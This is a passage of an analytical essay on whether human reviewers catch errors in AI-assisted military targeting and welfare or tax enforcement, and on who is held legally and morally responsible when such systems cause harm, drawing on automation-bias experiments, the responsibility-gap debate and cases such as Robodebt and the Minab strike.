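| IRS audits of EITC claims: for most selections, nobody | Nothing | None | Does not apply | Nothing to count |

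The Israeli military disputes the first row. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also call the early reports that reviews lasted seconds "likely incorrect", citing later Washington Post reporting.

Counting refusals would help settle such disputes, even if nobody knew which proposals were wrong, because reviewers cannot catch more errors than the number of proposals they refuse. If 10% of the names on a list are mistakes and officers refuse 1% of the names, they catch at most a tenth of the mistakes.

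A high refusal rate, like that of the Dutch officials, proves less, because reviewers can catch cases where the machine misapplies a rule and still enforce a rule that is itself bad.

### When the machine gives bad advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked 135 students and 423 Americans recruited online to act as drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. Participants did not know that the robot disagreed with half of their answers, whether or not those answers were right.

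The robot told all the participants beforehand that it could make mistakes. When it disagreed with them, the students changed their answer 58% of the time and the online participants 67%. The students' first answers were right in 72% of rounds, but after the robot disagreed, they were right only 54% of the time. The online participants' accuracy fell from 65% to 41%.

Someone who is right 72% of the time should usually defer to an adviser who is right 90% of the time. But the participants had no evidence that the robot was that accurate, yet those recruited online rated it as more capable of the task than themselves. Participants also could not look at the marked picture again, so they had to weigh the robot's opinion against memory alone. An analyst who can replay the drone footage is in a better position. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task bears no resemblance to real military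 procedures.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, on a task closer to a soldier's work. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it in 23% of these rounds.

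People with the least background in AI switched their answers in an estimated 20% of the rounds with AI advice. The figure rose to 25% for those with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge may therefore make people easier to sway, which is a reason to test a short training course before relying on it. The advice was right or wrong at random, so these figures include switches to right answers and don't show how often the advice misled people.

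### How future officers compared with civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, when the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the civilians, after adjustment for differences such as sex and practice scores.

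This difference is encouraging, although training may not explain all of it. The cadets were much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in practice, compared with 52% for the civilians, which is little better than chance. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this gap in accuracy, but they could not adjust for the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became common.

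They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would mean that people distrust good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. That figure is doubtful. The civilians' total of 1,592 rounds is close to what one gets by counting every easy round with AI advice:

702 people × 5 rounds × 45% ≈ 1,580

The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer, so the participant had nothing to change. If so, the 8% and 18% are also too low as measures of how often people gave in when the AI contradicted them.

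The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right. An officer who responds to such descriptions can be misled by a supplier's marketing.

### What the experiments leave out

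Reviewers may accept advice about some people more readily than about others. In two experiments, participants received predictions of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. They showed no general automation bias, but they tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Advice from an algorithm and from a human expert had much the same effect. An office's staff could therefore refuse a reasonable share of flags overall while approving those against one group with little scrutiny, so the office should also count refusals by group.

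People may also distrust a machine's moral judgment while trusting it on matters of fact. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and others expressed similar doubts. But an officer checking a target list mostly relies on the machine for facts, such as who owns a phone.

People may keep making an AI system's errors after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its mistakes without it. A second reviewer who has worked with the same system for months may therefore be less independent than their formal role implies.

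None of these experiments tested serving targeting officers or tax auditors at work. Students and online volunteers have no commander waiting for a list, no experience of the system's past performance and no career at stake. Professionals might catch more errors because they know the job, or fewer because they are tired and under pressure to agree.

The experiments also used a machine that erred far more often than an agency would knowingly tolerate. Rare errors are probably harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people accept more wrong advice from software that is consistently accurate than from software whose accuracy varies.

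The Dutch finance ministry's study of benefit files comes closer to testing working officials. But most of those officials apparently never saw a score, so the study does not show how officials respond when they see one.

### Whether a human decision is enough

Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "we follow the law and humans make decisions," Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using AI lawfully. These statements cover who approves a strike and who is responsible for it, but not how often the person approving it notices a mistake.

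At *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a September 2026 hearing of the House of Representatives' bipartisan Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, witnesses questioned whether a person's approval shows that the person exercised judgement. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as Military Times reported. She argued that the person pressing it often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that a compressed kill chain makes it difficult to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised judgement.

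In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight. He concluded that they rest on an untested assumption that people can provide the oversight required. Most research, he says, suggests people cannot do this reliably. A requirement for human oversight then makes a faulty system look acceptable, and agencies and suppliers can shift the blame for its errors to junior staff.

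Robodebt fits this argument well, because the manual step that the minister introduced in 2017 left the unlawful formula in place. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a US Senate committee approved a defence bill that emphasises human judgement and responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. A bill like this creates the risk Green describes unless the Pentagon also has to prove that the human judgement works.

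Green would make an agency justify its algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain democratic approval before using it. He does not want the machine to decide alone. The review would not slow individual decisions, because it comes before adoption. Armies could hardly publish everything such a review needs, but a parliamentary committee could examine it in private.

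Defenders of military AI point out that people also make fatal mistakes without it, or by overruling it. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the warship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. Fatal accidents with Patriot missiles in 2003 involved the opposite error. According to Horowitz and Kahn, a mistake by the automated system and a habit of defaulting to its settings contributed to three deaths.

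A few disasters cannot show which error is more common. To find out, an army would have to give the same cases to people alone, the software alone, and people using the software. The third group might not do best, since Holbrook's students were less accurate after the robot disagreed with them than they had been on their own.

AI could also help with the checking. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told the hearing that it can verify intelligence and detect changes in images. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, suggests using a second AI as a "live red team" to challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This is promising only if the second system does not rely on the same database as the first. According to the commentary, questioning a machine's reasoning can also use up the time the machine has saved.

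### Evidence, time and freedom to refuse

A reviewer needs evidence that did not come from the machine. At the hearing, the commission gave an example from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. An American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He looked one of them in the eye, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Software that labelled them as armed men firing a weapon would have been correct, but Ellison also needed to know whether they were attacking.

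The independent evidence might be a recent photograph for a building or a payslip for a tax return. If finding and studying a photograph takes ten minutes per target, checking a thousand targets takes about 167 hours of staff time. Seventeen people working at the same time could finish in one ten-hour day, so the check would delay the attack by a day at most.

Counting only the pace of strikes can make the time available look shorter than it is. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision:

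86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000 = 86.4 seconds

This is the average interval between strikes. It would be the time for each decision only if one team made every decision in sequence. Fifty reviewers working ten hours each could spend half an hour on every target. The constraint is the number of qualified reviewers, which the Pentagon reduced before the Iran war by cutting its civilian-harm teams.

If a missile launcher will drive away in four minutes, a ten-minute check means losing it, and it may fire at someone else. An army can reasonably accept a shorter check in that case, but the same urgency does not justify a shorter check of a building that has stood in the same place for years. Time pressure also seems to make people rely more on advice. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's survey switched answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, when they had less time or could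 see less of the aircraft.

If a refund is already frozen, a slower check costs the government little but may leave the taxpayer unable to pay her rent. Tax offices should therefore pay undisputed amounts while they check the rest. Tax offices and militaries also need a rule for cases that no one reviews before the deadline. If these cases automatically become tax bills or targets, they bypass human review. Letting them lapse keeps review mandatory, though some tax cheats and fighters will escape.

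Reviewers also have to be free to refuse. An officer who can approve a target with one click but must defend each refusal to a superior has a good reason to approve. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, describes military software that sets quotas for hits and rewards units with points for further weapons. Hehir campaigns for limits on such systems and does not name the software, but any such reward would discourage refusals. Commanders could instead ask for a one-sentence reason for every approval. At a minute each, that would add about 17 hours of work for 1,000 targets, spread over the whole staff. Commanders could also judge reviewers by the accuracy of their decisions, since rewarding refusals alone would bias reviewers toward refusing.

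### Error rates, planted cases and logs

An officer learns more from being told that "eight of the last hundred names at this score were wrong" than that the system was "extensively tested". To measure this error rate, staff could draw 400 names at random and investigate each for an hour without seeing the scores. If the true rate is 10%, the measured rate will usually be between about 7% and 13%. The work takes 400 hours, but it need not delay any strike if the army does it before relying on the system. The army has to repeat the measurement when it changes the cut-off score or moves to another region.

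Tax offices can use random audits to find out the correct answer, which is much harder for armies to establish. Feldstein asked at the hearing to what extent the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes.

How often reviewers catch the machine's errors has to be measured separately from how often the machine makes them. An agency can do this by mixing cases with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work, as airport security does by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of luggage. Suppose a targeting staff receives 20 planted errors among 1,000 real proposals and rejects 12 of the 20. Its estimated catch rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If the staff caught the same share of 200 planted errors over several weeks, the range would narrow to roughly 53–67%.

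Reviewing 20 planted cases at ten minutes each takes a little over three hours. The agency should plant correct proposals as well as wrong ones, or staff could score perfectly by refusing everything. In a targeting system, the software must remove every planted case before it can reach a weapon. If the army cannot guarantee that, it should run the test on a separate copy of the system. A tax office can use invented taxpayers with less danger, provided that no letter goes to a real address.

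Logs take the least time because software can keep them automatically. A useful log records the model version, the evidence the reviewer opened, how long they looked at it, and what they decided and why. It cannot always show how the machine produced its recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the hearing that this can be difficult to reconstruct for complex systems. An investigator could still use the log to establish that a reviewer spent nine seconds on a file and never opened the photograph.

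Logs might also improve the review. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their decisions. Logs can have this effect only if someone reads them. Klasing proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI contributed to an incident. The law does not specifically require this. In May, the Pentagon's inspector general found that funding had ended for the platform meant to manage its data on civilian harm.

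## Who is held responsible when the decision is wrong

A log can show that a reviewer never opened the photograph, but not whether it is fair to blame her for the deaths that followed. Some philosophers argue that it may be unfair to blame anyone for the actions of a machine that learned its behaviour. Legal responsibility has to be assessed separately for the officer, the commander, the state, the supplier and the tax official, because something different must be proved against each.

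### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name in 2004. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
2. Nobody has enough control over a machine that keeps learning while it is in use, because nobody can predict what it will do.
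3. For some of the harm such machines cause, it is therefore unjust to hold anyone responsible.

To support the second premise, Matthias describes how programmers gradually lose control. In an ordinary program, they write every line and anyone can check it, so an error is always the programmer's. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read, so people can find out what it has learned only by testing it. A machine that learns by trial and error on the job has to make mistakes to improve. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will fall in the long run, but could not have foreseen that particular wait.

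Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Its programmers can reply that it has learned from experience since they built it, and the officer who sent it did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that we owe this to the enemy and to grieving relatives. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who act on their own decisions but are too young to be blamed.

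Sparrow's imagined weapon has something like beliefs and desires of its own. He accepts that officers remain responsible for what existing weapons do, as they are when an artillery shell lands off target. He thinks that requiring a person to approve each strike would avoid the problem for some time, but warns that a version of it returns when that person relies on information from an AI, as a pilot does when a display marks an aircraft as hostile. Lavender and Maven are more like that display than like the weapon he imagined.

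### Control over a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control but argues that commanders have it. An officer who orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region does not control which truck it hits, but he controls whether it might hit anything, because without his order it would stay on the ground. Himmelreich compares him to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer is plainly responsible even though he cannot control which of them dies.

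A commander may even be nearly certain that some mistake will happen. Suppose that 10% of the names on a target list are wrong and that the errors are independent of each other. If he orders attacks on 100 of these people, the probability that every name is right is

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003

or about 1 in 38,000. He does not know which names are wrong, but he can be practically sure that some are.

Matthias anticipated an answer of this kind and rejected it in a footnote, because a statistic about lifts in general does not guarantee that any one lift will work. That is true, but it matters less than he suggests. The commander needs to know how often the list is wrong, so that he can refuse to use it if the error rate is too high. He can make that decision without a guarantee about any one name.

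Himmelreich does not claim that the commander is always to blame. In another of his examples, a mountain rescue leader sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. The leader has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise, even if it was right. She is to blame only if she was negligent or reckless. Himmelreich also treats knowledge as a separate condition, so a commander might have an excuse if a supplier had misled them about the error rate.

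According to Champagne's *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, the philosopher Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may arise but thinks they need not worry us much, since anyone who was careless or malicious is still to blame. Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is by definition a problem, just as a calamity is by definition bad. That definition shows little about how common or serious such gaps are. Champagne also says that only autonomy resembling free will creates a gap. None of the systems used in Gaza, Iran or the tax offices has anything like free will, so by that standard none of them creates one.

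### How far the documented cases fit

Robodebt does not meet Matthias's second premise. People wrote the formula, and anyone who read it could predict how it would treat a student's irregular earnings. The error at Minab came from a database entry that staff had failed to correct for years. The Dutch model did learn from examples, so its developers may have been unable to predict a particular parent's score. But they chose nationality as an indicator, and other officials decided to reclaim the full benefit when a parent had left a small sum unpaid.

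Lavender fits best, because nobody could have foreseen from its design that it would mistake one particular man for a fighter. But commanders who knew the result of the army's own sample, in which officers say about one name in ten was wrong, had control over the risk in Himmelreich's sense. There is also no public evidence that Lavender kept learning by itself during the war.

A drone that searches a town for vehicles and learns as it flies would come closer to Sparrow's case, though somebody would still have decided to release it there.

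### When the nearest operator takes the blame

A person can also receive too much blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares a human operator with little control over an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by switching off emergency pumps. They thought the system had too much water, partly because the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator. Managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error.

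Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

There is no public record so far of a junior reviewer being made the scapegoat for Lavender, Minab or the Dutch model. In the benefit cases, officials instead blamed the people the systems had flagged, treating Dutch parents as fraudsters and telling Australians to disprove their debts. Military operators could still become scapegoats, because an inquiry can more easily identify the person who approved a target than everyone who decided how fast approvals had to be made.

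### What a war crimes prosecutor has to prove

An attack can violate the law of war without anyone having committed a crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), a prosecutor must normally prove intent and knowledge. An officer who attacks a school is guilty if he meant to attack civilians or a civilian building. If he honestly believed it was a barracks, he did not have that intent, even if he was careless.

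Trusted software makes it easier for an officer to claim he believed the target was a fighter, and harder for anyone to disprove it. He can point to the classification on his screen and to all the colleagues who accepted it. His defence weakens if he saw a playground in the photograph and decided not to ask. His position is less clear if he knows only that one name in ten is wrong, since he can still believe that each man is probably a fighter. The First Additional Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Approving a name after 20 seconds may therefore be unlawful, but it would be hard to prove that the officer meant to attack a civilian.

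Some courts have accepted less than full intent. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that wilful attacks on civilians include reckless ones. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the UN mission on Iran also relied on recklessness and classed the Minab strike as an indiscriminate attack. The ICC's judges have generally required more than recklessness, so the same evidence might not be enough for a conviction there.

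In Gaza, prosecutors might find it easier to bring a case over the families killed in the strikes than over the men Lavender misidentified. An officer who approves a night attack on a house and expects 15 civilians to die knows about those deaths, whether or not Lavender identified the target correctly. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the officer knew the deaths would be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. That is difficult, but it does not require explaining how the model works.

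IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that could make individuals responsible for what autonomous weapons do. One candidate is command responsibility, which makes military commanders liable if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a lower standard than intent. But the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine cannot commit one. If the reviewer's honest mistake means that he committed no crime either, the commander is not liable under this doctrine. Prosecutors would have to charge the commander for his own orders, such as one setting the permitted number of civilian deaths.

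Military discipline has a wider reach. Himmelreich quotes a US Army rule that commanders are responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do", and American military law punishes negligent dereliction of duty. These powers are not necessarily used. In 2015 an American gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The military disciplined 16 people administratively but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that they had not knowingly attacked a hospital.

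The ICC also needs jurisdiction, and the United States, Israel and Iran are not members. It claims jurisdiction over Gaza because Palestine is a member. In 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister, mainly over the withholding of food and other supplies. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, but prosecutors could then also investigate its crackdown on protesters.

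### State responsibility without a guilty officer

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, under a rule that dates to the Hague Convention of 1907. If they break the law of war, the state owes reparation, even if nobody can identify the officer at fault or prove what he intended. At Minab, the failure to verify the target would probably be enough to make the state responsible, whether or not anyone had been reckless.

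The families have few courts where they can claim that reparation. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italian courts could not hear claims against Germany over its forces' crimes in the Second World War, because states are immune from such claims in each other's courts. The American law that lets people sue the government excludes wartime combat and injuries suffered abroad. Iran could try to sue the United States at the International Court of Justice, but it would need a basis for jurisdiction. It has previously relied on a friendship treaty, from which the United States announced its withdrawal in 2018.

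Governments can still pay voluntarily. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

### Why suppliers seldom pay

Relatives of the airliner's passengers also sued the companies that built the warship's combat system, claiming the system was defective. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case. It held that the exception for combat protected the manufacturers as well as the government, because in battle nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people under attack.

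Another defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter's escape hatch. It protects a supplier from claims over a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about any dangers that only the supplier knew of. The last condition could weaken Palantir's defence if the company knew that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, though nobody has shown that it did. It is also unclear how well a rule from a case about a hatch applies to software that the supplier keeps updating.

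When Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data, it is describing how it divides work with the Pentagon. The terms of that division can settle which of the two pays the other, but the families in Minab never agreed to them. Criminal liability is even less likely, because to convict a company's manager of assisting a war crime, the ICC would need proof that the manager acted for the purpose of making the crime easier.

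### Ministers, civil servants and public money

In a parliamentary system, ministers must answer for their departments, even for mistakes they did not know about. The usual sanction is resignation, which does not require proof of guilt but may not last. Mark Rutte, for example, resigned and then led the next Dutch government. A minister who was deceived also faces much the same sanction as one who took part in the deception.

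Disciplinary law can draw that distinction, but an employer's power over officials usually ends when they leave, so Australia's public service could not penalise former officials over Robodebt. Australian and English law also allow claims for misfeasance in public office, where the claimant has to show that the official knew he was exceeding his powers or did not care whether he was. Such a claim might succeed against someone who had read the legal warnings about averaging, but it would fail against a clerk who sent out letters believing that the debts were lawful.

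Compensation from public funds reaches many people without any of this proof. The drawback is that taxpayers bear the cost, including the victims themselves.

### What followed in each case

| Case | Error | Who exposed it | Who explained it | Who was sanctioned | Who was compensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Men wrongly listed as fighters, by officers' accounts | Anonymous officers and journalists | The army, which disputes the account | Nobody publicly | Nobody publicly |
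| Minab | School listed as a military site | Journalists, unnamed officials, UN mission | A US admiral, in part | Nobody publicly | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Dutch benefits | Full repayment demanded over small faults; nationality used in scores | Ombudsman, data protection authority, parliament, Amnesty | Ministers and officials under oath | Cabinet resigned; ministry fined; no prosecutions | Recognised victims |
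| Robodebt | Debts calculated from averaged income | Recipients, a whistle-blower, courts, Royal Commission | Ministers and officials at the Royal Commission | 12 officials found in breach of the code; two findings of serious corrupt conduct; no prosecutions from that investigation | Recipients, through refunds and settlements |
| IRS audits | Black taxpayers audited more often | Researchers with access to tax data | IRS, which acknowledged the gap | Nobody publicly | No known scheme |
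| KMG Wires | Assessment cited invented judgments | The company | Tax department, which admitted an error | Nobody | Assessment cancelled, but no costs awarded |

### Is the software or the secrecy to blame?

In these six cases, the outcomes follow the powers of courts, parliaments and inquiries more closely than they follow the type of software. If learning software were the main reason why nobody answers for errors, the cases with the simplest errors should have the clearest outcomes. Robodebt fits this pattern. Minab does not, because the error was an outdated database entry, which is easy to understand, yet the Pentagon has not publicly sanctioned anyone. In the Netherlands, ministers had to testify under oath even though a learning model had selected some of the victims. Six cases are too few to prove that institutional powers matter more than software, and the table cannot include scandals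 that remain secret.

The Pentagon's handling of Minab supports the same explanation. Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported for CNN that initial assessments had pointed to American responsibility within a week. The usual next step is a full review of satellite images and other intelligence, typically by the Defense Intelligence Agency, but nobody had ordered one by early July. Central Command had also limited access to what investigators learned in interviews to a handful of officers, even though that information could have helped commanders still planning strikes avoid similar mistakes.

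A US official told Cohen that the formal investigation was meant to replace the usual review, and that the delay was due to failures going back years and involving several layers of the organisation. That is plausible, because officials told the Los Angeles Times that the strike resulted from many small decisions, which take time to investigate. But one of Cohen's sources said the review and the investigation could have run at the same time.

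When he announced the investigation in March, Hegseth promised, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). The general in charge came from outside Central Command, but his findings went first to that command, the organisation under investigation, in April.

Armies also treat mistakes made without AI very differently. In April 2024, Israeli drone strikes killed seven workers of the aid group World Central Kitchen, most of them foreigners. Within a week, the army published its initial findings and dismissed two officers. The army can evidently identify those responsible quickly when it wants to, or when other governments insist.

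The software is still part of the problem. It gives each person in the chain a plausible reason to believe that the target was lawful, which can defeat a criminal charge. It also helps armies to attack faster than anyone can investigate. At the American pace of about 340 targets a day in Iran, suppose that one strike in 20 needs an inquiry and that each inquiry takes 40 hours, both invented figures:

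- New inquiries per day: 340 ÷ 20 = 17
- Work per day: 17 × 40 hours = 680 hours
- Investigators needed: 680 ÷ 8 hours = 85

An army that hires more analysts and buys more software but still has only ten investigators will soon have a backlog of investigations. That is also an institutional failure, but without the software the army might never have worked fast enough to create the backlog.

### Compensation without proof of fault

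Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed "war torts", under which a state would have to compensate civilians without anyone proving individual guilt. She first made the proposal for autonomous weapons and later extended it to civilian harm in war generally. Matthias points to a similar arrangement outside war, where society shares the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, using taxes and insurance.

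This would help the families in Minab more than any search for a guilty officer, and nobody would have to establish whether AI contributed to the strike. One objection is that the states that bomb most would refuse to sign. Another is that compensation could become a fee for killing civilians. If a guided bomb costs $25,000 more than an unguided one and saves an average of one civilian life per strike, it is cheaper overall only when the state pays more than $25,000 for each death. Compensation therefore encourages care only if it is high enough, and it should never replace prosecution for deliberate crimes.

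A military office that decides compensation claims over its own strikes has a reason to reject them, while an international body would need access to evidence in a war zone. A state could start on its own by paying a fixed amount for each death claim accepted by judges outside the armed forces.

### Disclosure, logs and audits

More than 40 US senators asked Hegseth in March 2026 whether the military had used AI in targeting at Minab. Truthout's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026), which is highly critical of the Pentagon, reports that they had received no substantive answer by July. A law could require the military to record the use of AI for every strike. The record should state what the software did, for example whether it detected the target, ranked it or drafted the legal justification. A yes or no would soon be useless, because nearly every strike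 passes through a platform like Maven. A parliamentary committee could see the record at once and the public after a delay, since publishing it immediately could help an enemy.

*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that human decisions in war have always been opaque, and that AI systems can make them easier to trace by recording what information people considered and which options they rejected. It adds that this audit trail gives investigators the evidence they need to hold a commander to account. For that to work, the military would also have to preserve the logs.

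A log of clicks mostly records what the most junior person did. If it shows that a reviewer spent 20 seconds on a name but not who told him to hurry, it makes him a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for decisions he didn't control. The army should therefore also record who set the cut-off score, the number of civilian deaths permitted and the number of targets per day. Officers may respond by giving such orders orally. Courts could discourage this by presuming, in compensation claims, that missing records would have supported the victim. The presumption should not apply in criminal trials, where the prosecution has to prove guilt.

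Independent auditors could check whether the records are complete, but they need the power to demand documents and question staff. An audit without access to the evidence can be worse than none. In the Robodebt case, officials misled the Ombudsman, and ministers then used the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme. Even well-informed auditors may change little if the agency can ignore their recommendations, so it should have to adopt each one by a deadline or explain to parliament why it refused.

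### One named owner for each system

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for what autonomous machines do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. A similar rule for decision-support systems would require every army and tax office to name one senior official responsible for each system before using it.

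Sparrow would object that it is unfair to punish people for what they could not control. He is right about criminal punishment, since signing a form does not make anyone guilty of a crime. But an official can fairly agree to explain errors in public and to lose the post if the system fails badly. Himmelreich's rescue leader similarly has to answer for the risk she took, even if she is not to blame.

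The owner would need the power to switch the system off, or they would only be a more senior scapegoat. Under Robodebt, one department ran the scheme while another was responsible for the law, and each could blame the other. A single owner with access to the legal advice would have had to stop the income averaging or defend it personally. Officials change jobs, so the duty to explain should continue after they leave. The minister or commander who appointed the owner should also remain answerable, particularly for refusing the staff or time the owner asked for.
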